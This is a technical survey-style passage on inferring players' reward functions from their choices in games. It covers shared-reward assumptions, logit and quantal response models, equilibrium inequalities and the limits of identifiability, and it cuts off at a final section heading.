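# Inferring players' reward functions from their choices in games, and when it is safe to assume a shared one

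## Games, rewards and three meanings of a shared reward

Game theory studies situations in which what happens to each participant depends on the choices of all of them. An analyst usually starts from what the participants want and works out how they will act. Much of the time, though, the information comes the other way round. A traffic engineer has a record of the routes that drivers took, a biologist has film of animals foraging together, and each would like to know what the subjects were after. Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016), in *Inverse Game Theory*, put the question like this: given the players' equilibrium behaviour, which utilities could have motivated it? (Utility and payoff are the economists' words for what computer scientists call reward.)

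An observer sees players' actions but not their rewards, which makes rewards hard to infer even with one player. With several, each action depends both on what the player wants and on what it expects the others to do. *MA-UITD* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which infers rewards from recordings of foraging animals, gives the example of an animal that approaches a shared resource. It may want the resource, or it may be acting on a guess about how the other animal will behave. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) points out that the same action can also come from a wish to help, harm or manipulate others. For example, a chess player who deliberately holds back does not necessarily prefer losing.

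### Players, rewards and choices

A player is anyone or anything that makes a choice, such as a person, a firm, an animal or a program. Each player picks an action, and all the players' actions together form an outcome. A player's reward function assigns each outcome a number that represents how much the player values it. A co-player is another player in the same game, whose reward function the observer does not know.

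A single Prisoner's Dilemma is enough to show most of the difficulties. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Two shops that can keep their prices up or undercut each other are in roughly this position. Each cell below lists the row player's reward first, then the column player's.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
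| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Against a cooperator, a player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. Against a defector, the player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting therefore gives a higher reward whatever the other player does, although both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

A player usually does not know what its co-player will do, so it has to consider each action's expected reward, which is the average of the rewards the action might bring, weighted by their probabilities. If the co-player cooperates with probability q, the expected reward is 3q for cooperating and 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q for defecting. The gain from defecting is therefore 1 + q, which rises from 1 to 2 as q rises from 0 to 1.

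A strategy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly with some randomness, and an equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium) is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. The Prisoner's Dilemma has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players defect. It is unusual because a player can find its best action without predicting what its co-player will do. This is no longer true if a lone defector gets 2 instead of 5. A player then does better to cooperate if its co-player cooperates (3 instead of 2), but still does better to defect if its co-player defects (1 instead of 0). Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria of this changed game, called a stag hunt. Two stag-hunt players with identical rewards can therefore act in opposite ways because they expect different actions from their co-players, and an observer who ignores those expectations will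 wrongly infer that their rewards differ.

Real players also make mistakes. The standard way to allow for this is logit choice, in which a player takes better actions more often but not always. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(η × expected reward), where η (eta) sets how sharply the player responds to differences in reward. At η = 0 the player picks at random, and as η grows it almost always chooses the best action. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) explains that this formula describes a player that maximises its expected reward plus 1/η times the entropy, or randomness, of its own choice. With η = 1, a player in the running game defects about 88% of the time against an opponent certain to cooperate and about 73% of the time against one certain to defect. When every player makes logit choices against the others' actual choice probabilities,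 they are in a quantal response equilibrium. In the running game with η = 1, each player in this equilibrium defects about 77% of the time.

Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that works out good behaviour from a given reward. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines inverse reinforcement learning as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy (its strategy) or its observed behaviour. Suppose a player defects in 73 rounds out of 100 against a partner who always defects, and the observer has reason to think that η is 1. The logarithm of 73/27 is about 1, so the observer infers that this player gains about 1 by defecting against a defector. This is only the difference between two of the four numbers in the player's reward function.

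### A common reward, the same tastes, similar rewards

Researchers often have little data on any one player, so they may want to fit one reward function to a whole group. This assumes that the players share a reward, which can mean at least three things that are easy to confuse.

The strictest meaning is a common reward, where all players give every joint outcome the same value. Two people carrying a piano downstairs are close to this, since an outcome that is bad for one is about as bad for the other. Players with a common reward may fail to coordinate, but they have no conflict of interest.

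Players have the same tastes when they all apply the same reward function, each to its own position. In the running game, a player's reward is f(own action, co-player's action), where f(cooperate, cooperate) = 3, f(defect, defect) = 1, f(defect, cooperate) = 5 and f(cooperate, defect) = 0. The players have the same tastes because this function gives the reward for both. They do not have a common reward, because when only Row defects, Row gets 5 and Column gets 0. "The two players share a reward" is therefore true if it means that they have the same tastes and false if it means that they have a common reward. Someone who established that the players have the same tastes, but took this to mean a common reward, would wrongly conclude that they have no conflict.

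Players have similar rewards, a weaker condition, when their reward functions differ but come from a narrow distribution. For example, a lone defection might be worth 5 to one player, 4.7 to another and 5.2 to a third. How narrow the distribution must be depends on where the values lie. A spread of half a point either way around 5 changes nobody's best action. With the same spread around 3, players who value a lone defection above 3 would defect against a cooperator, while those who value it below 3 would not.

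Equal reward weights can mean that players have the same tastes or that they have a common reward, depending on what the features describe. In *Computational Rationalization*, Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011) give each player a separate list of features for each outcome and compute the player's reward as a weighted sum of those features, using the same weights for everyone. For drivers, the features might be one's own travel time and toll. Two drivers who dislike delay equally would each still prefer the other to take the slow road, so equal weights here mean the same tastes. Zhang and colleagues also use weighted features, but their features describe the joint state of the world and are the same for every agent, while each agent has its own weights. In that model, equal weights would imply a common reward.

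In the running game, the two selfish players have identical weights under one convention and very different weights under the other. If the features are "own number in the table" and "co-player's number", both players have weights (1, 0). If they are "Row's number" and "Column's number", Row has weights (1, 0) and Column has (0, 1). So a finding that players' weights are equal or close means little unless the reader knows which convention defines the features.

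Players with the same tastes can even have a common reward, depending on what those tastes are. Villin and Dimitrakakis model a player's effective reward as its own intrinsic reward plus λ times the average intrinsic reward of the others, where λ is the player's altruism level. Here, the numbers in the table are the intrinsic rewards. If both players have λ = 0, they are selfish and the game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both have λ = 1, they have a common reward: mutual cooperation gives each player 6, a lone defection by either gives each 5, and mutual defection gives each 2. Cooperating is then the better action whatever the co-player does. If both have λ = −1, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. The players have the same tastes in all three cases, so shared tastes alone are not enough to determine whether their interests agree.

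### What the estimate is for

Whether it is safe to assume a shared reward depends on how the estimated reward will be used, because an estimate can be excellent for one use and useless for another. The least demanding use is to predict how the same players will behave with the same partners under the same rules. Predicting what they will do with new partners or under new rules is harder. The estimate can also be used to choose outcomes for the players that are good by their own standards.

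Suppose that the observer only sees Row play against a co-player who always defects. Row's true rewards are those of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the observer infers those of the stag hunt, in which a lone defector gets 2. Under both reward functions, Row gains 1 by defecting against a defector. They therefore predict the same behaviour in this pairing, whether Row chooses perfectly or by the logit rule, and more data from it cannot distinguish them. If a co-player who always cooperates then replaces the first, the observer's estimate implies that Row does best by cooperating, when Row's best action is actually to defect.

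Bergerault and colleagues' main criticism of learning from a fixed pairing is that a reward that explains an agent's behaviour perfectly in one interaction may fail to predict how the same agent responds when its opponent changes strategy. One of their applications is wildlife protection, where rangers who have watched poachers react to one patrol schedule want to choose a better one. The new schedule is meant to change the poachers' behaviour, so a good fit to their behaviour under the old one gives little assurance. In *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues report a similar problem in practice, where rewards they learned naively tended to produce undesirable behaviour when optimised in games with different players from those in training.

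New rules raise the same issue. Waugh and colleagues separate predicting behaviour in the game already observed from transferring it to an unobserved game with the same features. Transfer is a large part of the reason for inferring rewards. A table of how often people defected is a good forecast while nothing changes, but it can't be used to predict the effect of a new fine. Someone who knows that a lone defection is worth 5 can subtract a fine of 3 and see that the Prisoner's Dilemma has become a stag hunt.

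Serving the players' interests asks for something else again, and better prediction does not always supply it. Consider an estimate that records only the gains from defecting: 2 for defecting against a cooperator, 1 for defecting against a defector, and 0 for cooperating in either case. It gets every difference that matters to a player's choice right, so it predicts play against any co-player whatever. But it values mutual defection at 1 for each player and mutual cooperation at 0. An arbitrator who relied on it to pick the outcome with the highest total reward would rank mutual cooperation last of the four, when by the true rewards it comes first. (The running game is also a potential game, meaning that one function records every player's gain from changing its own action, and a single reward of that sort has the same defect.)

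An arbitrator can also choose well for the players but predict their choices badly. This happens when it has the four true numbers but assumes that players never err. It will then expect them to defect every time, although at η = 1 they defect only about 77% of the time.

### Origins

Economists studied the problem first. Revealed preference theory, as described in Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah's survey *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024), starts from the observation that a shopper who buys one bundle of goods when another was cheaper reveals that he prefers the bundle he bought. If he later buys the other bundle when the first is cheaper, his revealed preferences form a cycle, and no sensible utility function explains both purchases. Echenique (2019), in *New developments in revealed preference theory*, traces the theory from Samuelson in 1938 through Houthakker in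 1950 to Afriat, who proved in 1967 that purchase data are consistent with utility maximisation if and only if they contain no such cycles.

In computer science, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, for a single agent acting over many steps. Its two intended uses were learning a skill from an expert and finding out what a natural system is optimising. The paper characterised the whole set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal. That set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, which is useless because it makes any behaviour optimal, just as a shopper who is indifferent between all bundles is consistent with any receipt. Both fields have therefore had to add assumptions to learn anything from the data, and a shared reward is one more assumption that an observer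 may add.

The extension to games dates from about 2010. In *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Natarajan, Kunapuli and colleagues learned the rewards of several agents from their uncoordinated behaviour, so that a central controller could coordinate them by optimising a weighted sum of those rewards. They tested the method on traffic routing. A year or so later, Waugh and colleagues argued that single-agent methods were inadequate for strategic play because they capture only one reward function and do not account for competitive or cooperative motives. They replaced the requirement that an agent behave optimally with a condition on regret, which measures how much a player could have gained by acting differently while the others acted as they did. Kuleshov and Schrijvers then joined the two traditions by describing each player's possible rewards with a set of linear inequalities,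 as revealed preference theory does. Observing more games can add inequalities and narrow the range of possible rewards.

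## Estimating rewards from play in one-shot games

A one-shot game ends once each player has chosen an action. An observer usually has records of many rounds, treats each round as a separate game, and calculates how often each player takes each action. To infer rewards from these frequencies, the observer has to assume something about how players choose, and the inferred rewards depend heavily on that assumption.

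Suppose a player in the running game defects in 82% of rounds against a partner who cooperates in half of them. If the observer assumes a Nash equilibrium, the player must be indifferent between its two actions, since otherwise it would always take the better one, so its expected gain from defecting is 0. Assuming logit choice with η = 1 instead, the observer would infer an expected gain of 1.5 from the same data.

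### Equilibrium as inequalities

Suppose both players defect in every round and this is an equilibrium. Row would not gain by switching to cooperation, so Row values mutual defection at least as much as cooperating alone. The observer learns nothing else about the four unknown numbers in Row's reward function.

The general condition has the same form. For every action a and every alternative b,

sum over s of p(a, s) × [r(a, s) − r(b, s)] ≥ 0.

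Here s is what the co-players do, p(a, s) is how often a and s occur together, and r is the player's unknown reward. The observer knows p, so the condition is linear in r. The condition defines a correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator such as a traffic light may signal to each player what to do and nobody gains by disobeying. A Nash equilibrium is the special case where the players choose independently.

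Finding rewards that satisfy a list of linear inequalities is a linear program, which computers solve in polynomial time (the work grows as a power of the problem's size, not exponentially). Computing a Nash equilibrium from known rewards is harder, because the strategies are now unknown and the same condition multiplies one player's probabilities by another's. No polynomial-time method is known for this, even with two players. Kuleshov and Schrijvers conclude that a Nash equilibrium is easy to rationalise although it is hard to compute. The observer's problem is easier because the players have supposedly found the equilibrium already. Kuleshov and Schrijvers also remark that people may not be playing equilibria if they are so hard to find, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

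Although the number of inequalities is manageable, there may be too many rewards to estimate. Twenty drivers who each choose between two roads can produce over a million outcomes, and each driver might value every one differently. Kuleshov and Schrijvers therefore work with games in which a player's reward is a sum of a few values. If a driver cares only about which road they are on and how many cars are on it, 40 numbers are enough to describe that driver's rewards. Kuleshov and Schrijvers show how to compute the inequalities for these numbers without listing the million outcomes, and do the same for several other families of games. An observer can also impose a shared reward by adding a few equations to the linear program that force different players' values to be equal, as Kuleshov and Schrijvers do for congestion games.

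The result depends on the observer knowing the structure of the game, meaning which players affect which others. If the observer must infer this too, the problem becomes NP-hard, so a fast general method would also solve a large class of problems for which no fast method is known. The proof encodes a logic puzzle whose solver must make at least one statement in every clause true without contradiction. Each clause becomes a game with three candidate networks, and choosing a network corresponds to choosing which statement to make true.

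*Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues, 2025) extends the fast methods to many games with continuous actions. It sets up a contest in which one side picks rewards to make the observed play look stable while the other looks for profitable deviations. The paper also points out that the set of rewards that explain some play can be convex (any average of two members is a member) even when the set of equilibria is not. In the stag hunt, for example, the players are in equilibrium if both always cooperate, both always defect or both cooperate half the time, but not at any rate in between. But any average of two reward functions that satisfy the linear inequalities also satisfies them.

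### Choosing among the solutions

As in the single-agent case, a reward of zero everywhere satisfies all of these inequalities. Multiplying a valid reward by any positive number also gives a valid reward. Kuleshov and Schrijvers deal with both problems by requiring a player's values to sum to 1. This excludes the zero reward but still allows a player to be indifferent, for example by valuing each of the four outcomes in the running game at 1/4. For such cases they suggest choosing the non-negative values with the greatest entropy. This looks like a mistake, since values that sum to 1 have the greatest entropy when they are all equal, which is the solution they wanted to avoid.

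Cui, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Game Theory: An Incenter-Based Approach*, offer a more principled choice. They study games with continuous actions, such as firms setting prices, where at equilibrium no feasible change in a player's own action would raise its reward. If rewards are linear in some unknown parameters, the parameter vectors that fit the data form a cone with its tip at zero. Their estimate is the incenter, the direction inside the cone whose angle to the nearest edge is largest. Because each edge comes from an observation, the incenter still fits the data under larger disturbances than any other direction would.

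In the running game, let G be the player's gain from defecting against a cooperator and H its gain from defecting against a defector. The true values are G = 2 and H = 1. If the player always defects against both kinds of partner, the observer learns only that G ≥ 0 and H ≥ 0. These points fill a quarter of the plane, and the incenter is the diagonal, G = H, about 18° from the true direction. The incenter could not have been more than 45° off, whereas a guess along one of the edges could have been off by 90°. It is therefore a cautious choice, but it adds no information about the player. It also depends on the units. If the observer had measured H in units half as large, the same rule would have given G = 2H in the original units, which happens to be right.

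Cui and colleagues tested their method on simulated firms, generating 500 exact equilibria for each of 50 random sets of true parameters. In price competition, the average distance between the estimated and true parameters was about 0.66 for the best version of their method, which had extra information about the form of the rewards, and 0.98 for the best rival method. In quantity competition, the distances were 0.56 and 1.09. They normalised the parameter vectors first, and if that means scaling them to length 1, a distance of 0.66 corresponds to an angle of almost 40°. Their method clearly improved on the earlier ones, but its error was still large even with 500 exact equilibria to learn from.

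Real players usually make some mistakes, so there may be no reward that satisfies all the inequalities. In that case, Cui and colleagues look for the parameters that violate them least.

### Regret and maximum entropy

Waugh and colleagues allow for imperfect play from the start, and they predict behaviour without first settling on a reward. For each possible switch from one action to another, they compute the player's average regret at not switching, which depends on the unknown weights the player puts on the features of an outcome. They then require the predicted behaviour to have no more regret than the observed behaviour, whatever the weights are, because the observer doesn't know the true ones. If this failed for some weights, players with those weights would prefer what they actually did to what the observer predicts.

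These infinitely many conditions reduce to a finite set of linear ones, which require the regrets of the predicted behaviour to be weighted averages of the observed regrets. Many distributions over outcomes usually qualify. Waugh and colleagues choose the most random one, meaning the one with the greatest entropy, which also has the smallest worst-case prediction error. Under this distribution, an outcome's probability falls exponentially with its regret. The calculation also produces a set of weights for every possible switch, and averaging these gives an estimate of the reward.

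The amount of data needed grows slowly with the size of the game, because the method uses average regrets and does not estimate the probability of each outcome. It grows with the logarithm of the product of the number of switches and the number of features. For seven drivers with four routes and four features each, the formula requires about 1,900 observations to bring the error in regret below a tenth of its maximum scale with 95% confidence. For 14 drivers it requires about 2,040, although the number of outcomes rises from about 16,000 to 268 million.

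Their experiment used the seven-driver game, with simulated drivers who mostly wanted a short journey and cared a little about petrol. The method came close to its best accuracy with only 16 observations. Counting how often each outcome occurred became more accurate than the method, but only after 10,000 observations. They then changed the game and compared the method with a logistic model, which relates the probability of an outcome directly to its features. The figures below are prediction errors (log-loss). The true behaviour scores about 2.7 and a uniform guess about 6.8.

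| Change to the game | Logistic model | Regret-based method |
|---|---|---|
| New highway | 4.177 | 3.093 |
| One more driver | 4.060 | 3.477 |
| Petrol shortage | 3.498 | 3.137 |
| Roadworks | 3.345 | 2.965 |

This is good evidence that motives transfer better than habits do, at least when the assumptions hold. They held here by construction, because the drivers all had the same weights and played close to a correlated equilibrium. The experiment measured only predictions, and Waugh and colleagues do not report how close the estimated weights came to the true ones.

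### Reading rewards off mistakes

Inequalities show which action a player prefers, but say little about how strongly. A player who always defects might gain 1 by it or 100. If players make logit choices, though, they make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones, and an observer can use the frequency of mistakes to measure the strength of a preference. Dividing the logit probability of defecting by that of cooperating and taking logarithms gives

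log [P(defect) / P(cooperate)] = η × expected gain from defecting.

For the player who defects 82% of the time, the left side is log(82/18), or about 1.5, so with η = 1 the expected gain is also about 1.5. The partner cooperates half the time, so G/2 + H/2 = 1.5. The true values G = 2 and H = 1 satisfy this equation, but so do G = 3 and H = 0. Observing the player with a partner who cooperates at a different rate would give a second equation. The calculation assumes the player correctly expects how often the partner cooperates, which is wrong for players who are still learning.

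The method works best on players who often choose both actions, because the estimate becomes unreliable when one action is rare. With 100 rounds, the standard error of the log-odds is about 0.26 for a player who defects 82% of the time, but about 1 for a player who defects 99% of the time. If the player never cooperates, the estimated gain from defecting is infinite.

In *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) develop this inversion for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. They assume that the players are in a quantal response equilibrium and that the observer knows η. If the players have m and n actions, the log-odds give m − 1 equations from one player and n − 1 from the other. One payoff table describes both players, so all m + n − 2 equations constrain the same unknowns. This is much like assuming a shared reward, except that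 the sign is reversed for one player.

Even so, a game in which two players have ten actions each gives 18 equations for a payoff table of 100 numbers. Liao and colleagues therefore assume that each payoff is a weighted sum of d known features, with d unknown weights. They prove that the weights are unique exactly when d of the equations are independent (the rank condition). To estimate the weights, the observer counts how often each player takes each action, then finds the weights that best fit the equations by least squares. The squared error of the estimated payoff table shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of rounds, so halving the error takes four times as much data.

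Matching pennies shows how the rank condition can fail. Each player shows heads or tails, and one player wins the stake if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. In equilibrium both choose at random, whatever the stake. Every equation therefore reduces to 0 = 0, and no amount of data reveals the stake. When the condition fails, Liao and colleagues report a set of weights that, with high probability, contains every feasible solution of limited size. As N grows, the set converges to these solutions at a rate of 1/√N. It should not shrink to a point, because more than one solution is feasible.

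### When η is unknown

The observer rarely knows η. The player who defects 82% of the time may gain 1.5 and have η = 1, or gain 0.5 and have η = 3. The log-odds depend only on the product of the gain and η, so the observer cannot tell a careful player with little at stake from a careless one with a lot at stake. Not knowing η also makes players harder to compare. If the first player gains 1.5 with η = 1, a second player with the same gain but η = 2 defects about 95% of the time. An observer who uses η = 1 for everybody will conclude that the second player gains 3, and will wrongly infer that the two have different tastes.

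Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, estimate the reward and the temperature (1/η) together, again for zero-sum games with known features. They first estimate the ratio of the weights to the temperature with the same least-squares step. To separate the two, they assume the observer knows the Euclidean length of the weight vector. The solution is then unique if and only if the rank condition holds and the players don't choose uniformly at random. Errors in both estimates shrink at a rate of 1/√N, provided every action has some minimum probability.

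In the main comparison, each player had ten actions, the payoffs had five features, the true weights had length 1 and the true temperature was 2. After 10,000 rounds, the average error in the weights was 0.12. The version with a fixed temperature had an error of 0.14 when the temperature was set to the correct value, 0.50 when it was set to 1 and 1.04 when it was set to 4.

Virk and colleagues take this as proof that the joint method is necessary, but the errors with the wrong temperature are almost entirely errors of scale. Assuming a temperature of 1 instead of 2 halves the estimated weights, which produces an error of 0.5 because the true weight vector has length 1. Assuming 4 doubles them and produces an error of 1. The joint method avoids these errors because it starts with the true length, which an observer of real players is no more likely to know than the temperature. Virk and colleagues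 also gave the method lengths that were wrong by factors from 0.1 to 10. The estimated temperature was then wrong by the same factor, while the direction of the weights stayed accurate.

Under these assumptions, play reveals only how much a player cares about one feature relative to another. That is often enough for a forecaster, but not for an arbitrator who wants to add up several people's rewards, because scaling everyone's weights to the same length assumes that they all care equally strongly.

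### Testing the choice model

The logit rule is a special case of a more general theory of mistakes, in which a player adds a random error to the expected reward of each action and takes the action with the highest total. The logit formula follows if the errors are independent and come from one particular distribution. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2008), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that without assumptions about the distribution of errors, the theory predicts nothing, even when the observer knows the rewards. Any pattern of behaviour in any one-shot game is a quantal response equilibrium for some distribution of errors.

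Suppose, for example, that a player would gain 1.5 by defecting but cooperates 90% of the time. The analyst can explain this by assuming that cooperation has no error and that the error on defection is −2 with probability 0.9 and +18 with probability 0.1. The average error is zero, so the player has no overall bias against defecting. But in nine rounds out of ten, defection seems 0.5 worse than cooperation, so the player cooperates. A good fit is therefore no evidence for the theory if the analyst was free to choose the error distribution.

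Goeree, Holt and Palfrey had replied to an earlier draft in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2005). They accepted that the theory needs restrictions and proposed some mild ones, mainly that players take better actions more often than worse ones, and take an action more often when its reward rises. The first restriction always holds if errors are independent and have the same distribution for every action. With two actions, the difference between their errors is then as likely to be positive as negative, so a player can't choose the worse action more than half the time. The player in the example would refute this version of the theory.

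This reply works well in a laboratory, where the experimenter sets the payoffs and so knows which action is worse. An observer inferring the rewards doesn't know this, and would conclude that the player prefers to cooperate. The observer can still test whether the player's choices are consistent across situations. In the running game, the logit rule implies that the log-odds of defecting rise linearly with the partner's rate of cooperation. Two partners with different rates are enough to fit the line, and a third can show that the relationship isn't linear. The simulated games of Virk and colleagues have 18 equations for five weights, which in real data would leave 13 for checking the model.

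In *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2019) applied a consistency test of this kind, without assuming the logit form, to laboratory data from a series of games related to matching pennies. They rejected the quantal response hypothesis for the pooled data, but could not reject it for more than half of the individual subjects. So noisy choice may describe many people fairly well even when a single model does not fit the whole group.

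### Separating reward from irrationality

People make systematic mistakes as well as random errors. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that we can't learn these mistakes from behaviour by looking for its simplest explanation. An explanation here combines a reward function with a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. Observers see only the behaviour, and many pairs of planner and reward function produce the same behaviour.

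The player who defects 82% of the time could have an expected gain of 1.5 and η = 1. It could also have an expected gain of −1.5 and η = −1, which would mean it wants to cooperate but usually does the opposite. Or it could want nothing and have a planner that defects 82% of the time regardless of the reward. All three explanations fit its choices perfectly, and no further data would distinguish them, because each reward can be paired with a planner that reproduces the player's behaviour in every situation.

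Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't reliably identify the player's true reward either. Take the shortest computer program that encodes the player's true reward and planner. Someone could turn it into a program for the opposite pair by adding one instruction that reverses the reward and another that makes the planner reverse it back. A similarly small change gives the program for the player who wants nothing. These absurd explanations are therefore at most slightly more complex than the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann expect them to be simpler in practice, since a true account of a person would have to describe a complicated set of biases. Anyone who tried to help the player by acting on the reversed reward would give it the outcomes it likes least.

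They conclude that the observer has to add assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that these cannot come from observing behaviour. The estimators for games all contain such assumptions. Equilibrium inequalities assume that players make no mistakes. Logit inversion assumes that players make a mistake less often the more reward it loses them, which is what a positive η means. Virk and colleagues need this assumption too. Their equations still hold if the signs of both the weights and the temperature are reversed, and the length of the weights is unchanged, so only the requirement of a positive temperature excludes the reversed solution.

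An experiment with a fine shows how much an observer can learn by making such an assumption. Suppose the observer charges the player 1 for each defection. If the player had an expected gain of 1.5 before the fine and η = 1, it will now defect 62% of the time. If it had a gain of 0.5 and η = 3, it will defect 18% of the time, and if it had a gain of −1.5 and η = −1, 92%. The fine therefore settles both the scale and the sign, provided that it lowers the player's reward for defecting by exactly 1. If a player with η = −1 enjoyed paying fines, its expected gain would instead rise from −1.5 to −0.5, and it would also defect 62% of the time. To rule this player out, the observer has to assume that people would rather keep their money.

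## What choices cannot reveal, and what varying the partners adds

If a player makes logit choices, some changes to its rewards leave every choice probability the same. An observer cannot rule out these changes with any amount of data, even when sure that the choices are logit. The table lists the changes, where r is the true reward, a is the player's own action and s is what the co-players do. The last row applies to games with many steps, where x is the current state of the world and x′ is the next one.

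| Change | New reward | Why the choices stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | r(a, s)/c, with cη in place of η | Logit choices depend only on η × reward |
| Constant shift | r(a, s) + b | Every action gains b |
| Term in the co-players' actions | r(a, s) + h(s) | Every action gains the same expected amount |
| Potential-based shaping | r + γφ(x′) − φ(x) | The additions cancel over time |

A fine of known size can determine the scale, and a constant shift is mostly harmless because adding 100 to every outcome doesn't change anyone's ranking of them. The term h(s) is a much more serious problem than either.

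### Rewards that depend only on the co-player

If the co-players choose s with probability q(s), adding h(s) to the player's reward raises the expected reward of every action by the same amount, the sum of q(s) × h(s) over all s. In the logit formula, this multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by the same factor, which cancels. A player who never errs also ignores h, because its choice depends only on differences in expected reward between its own actions. The argument holds for any q, and therefore for any partner.

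In the running game, the gains from defecting (2 against a cooperator, 1 against a defector) determine all of a player's choices. Those choices therefore don't reveal the player's average reward over its own two actions, which is 4 if the co-player cooperates and 0.5 if it defects. The player's own choice moves its reward only 1 above or below the first average and 0.5 above or below the second. In *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2011) call the part of the reward that depends only on the others' actions the non-strategic part. Here it accounts for most of the variation in the player's reward. A player forced to cooperate with a cooperator gets 3, while a player free to choose against a defector gets at most 1.

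Subtracting 6 from both rewards a player gets when its co-player cooperates makes mutual cooperation worth −3, a lone defection −1, a lone cooperation 0 and mutual defection 1. The player still gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator and 1 by defecting against a defector, so it acts the same as the original player in every pairing. But it dislikes its co-player's cooperation and likes mutual defection best. An observer who sees two players defect 77% of the time can't tell whether they are stuck in a Prisoner's Dilemma or getting what they want.

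Choices reveal h if the player can influence what its co-player does. If an experimenter lets the player pick its partner, the original player will prefer a cooperator and the altered one a defector. The observer can also infer h by making assumptions about its form. Suppose the numbers in the table are amounts of money and the observer assumes that players value only their own money, at a constant rate. The gains from defecting then give the rate, and the rate gives h. But here the information about h comes from the assumption. The player who dislikes cooperation violates that assumption, and its choices would not show this.

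### Shaping in games with many steps

In a Markov game, the players act over many steps, and their joint actions also change the state of the world. A reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as one now, where the discount factor γ is below 1. Shaping adds γφ(x′) − φ(x) to the reward for each step from state x to state x′, where the potential φ can be any function of the state. On a path through states x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, the first addition contains +γφ(x₁) and the second, after discounting, contains −γφ(x₁), so these terms cancel. All the later terms cancel in the same way, leaving only −φ(x₀), which the player can't change.

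For example, let γ be 0.9, and let φ be 10 inside a room and 0 outside. Shaping then gives the player a reward of 9 for entering, −1 for each step it stays and −10 for leaving. If it enters and leaves at the next step, its discounted total is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. If it enters and stays forever, the discounted penalties for staying add up to 9, so the total is again 0. A player with these rewards is therefore indifferent to the room, although the individual rewards suggest that it likes entering and dislikes staying.

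Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that, in one kind of Markov game, an observer can determine a player's own reward up to shaping. The players must be in a quantal response equilibrium, the observer must know η and how much the players care about each other, and each player's own reward must depend only on the state and its own action. Because the reward can't depend on where the player actually ends up, the shaping term has to use the expected potential of the next state. This expectation depends on the co-players, so observing the player with different partners can help distinguish rewards that differ only by shaping. Suppose a new partner blocks the door to the room half the time. A step towards the door now leads inside only half the time, so a bonus of 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5 would be enough to cancel the later charges. A player who still gets 9 for trying gains more than the charges take away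 and will keep trying, while a player with no rewards will continue to choose at random.

### All the rewards that fit

An observer can report every reward function consistent with the data instead of choosing one estimate. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) defines the feasible reward set as all the rewards under which the observed play would be a Nash equilibrium.

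They illustrate it with a stag hunt in which the observer sees both hunters go for the stag. This shows only that neither hunter would gain by switching to hare alone, so the feasible set includes some very different games. In one, the hunters get 2 each if both hunt stag, 0 each if only one does and −1 each if neither does. Hunting stag is then best whatever the other hunter does, so both hunting hare is no longer an equilibrium. In another, a hunter who switches to hare alone still gets 2 and leaves the other with −1, and both get −10 if both hunt hare. This game has new equilibria in which one hunter hunts stag and the other hunts hare.

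A single agent's optimal policies are all equally good for it, but different equilibria of a game can give the players different rewards. An observer who picks the wrong equilibrium can therefore mispredict the players' rewards.

Freihaut and Ramponi also give a formula for the set when the players don't randomise. Each player's reward is a shaping term minus a penalty that applies when only that player departs from the equilibrium. The formula, as printed, appears to be too narrow. In the stag hunt, a hunter would have to get the same reward from stag and hare whenever the other hunts hare, which isn't true in either of the games above. The formula should leave the reward unconstrained at outcomes where the co-players depart from the equilibrium.

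They then ask how many samples an observer needs to estimate the set if it can sample any state and joint action it likes. Up to logarithmic factors, the number is of the order

γ²R²X × A₁A₂…Aₙ / [(1 − γ)⁴ε²],

where R is the largest possible reward, X is the number of states and Aᵢ is the number of actions open to player i. The error ε is the most that any player could gain by deviating in the true game if everyone followed an equilibrium calculated from an estimated reward. The number rises steeply with the number of players, because their action counts are multiplied together. With five actions each, two players have 25 joint actions and seven have 78,125. Looking further ahead is expensive too, as raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by about 12,000. And all these samples only locate the feasible set. With unlimited data the observer would know exactly which rewards fit, and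 both of the strange stag hunts would still be among them.

Freihaut and Ramponi's remedy is to assume that players make logit choices. They and Villin and Dimitrakakis say that this makes the equilibrium unique, but it does so only if the players are noisy enough. With η = 4, the stag hunt in which a lone defector gets 2 has three quantal response equilibria, where both players cooperate about 98%, 50% or 2% of the time. An observer can still work back from the observed frequencies to the rewards, because the calculation uses whatever play occurred. But even the correct rewards allow three different predictions of how the players will behave.

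### What a second partner adds

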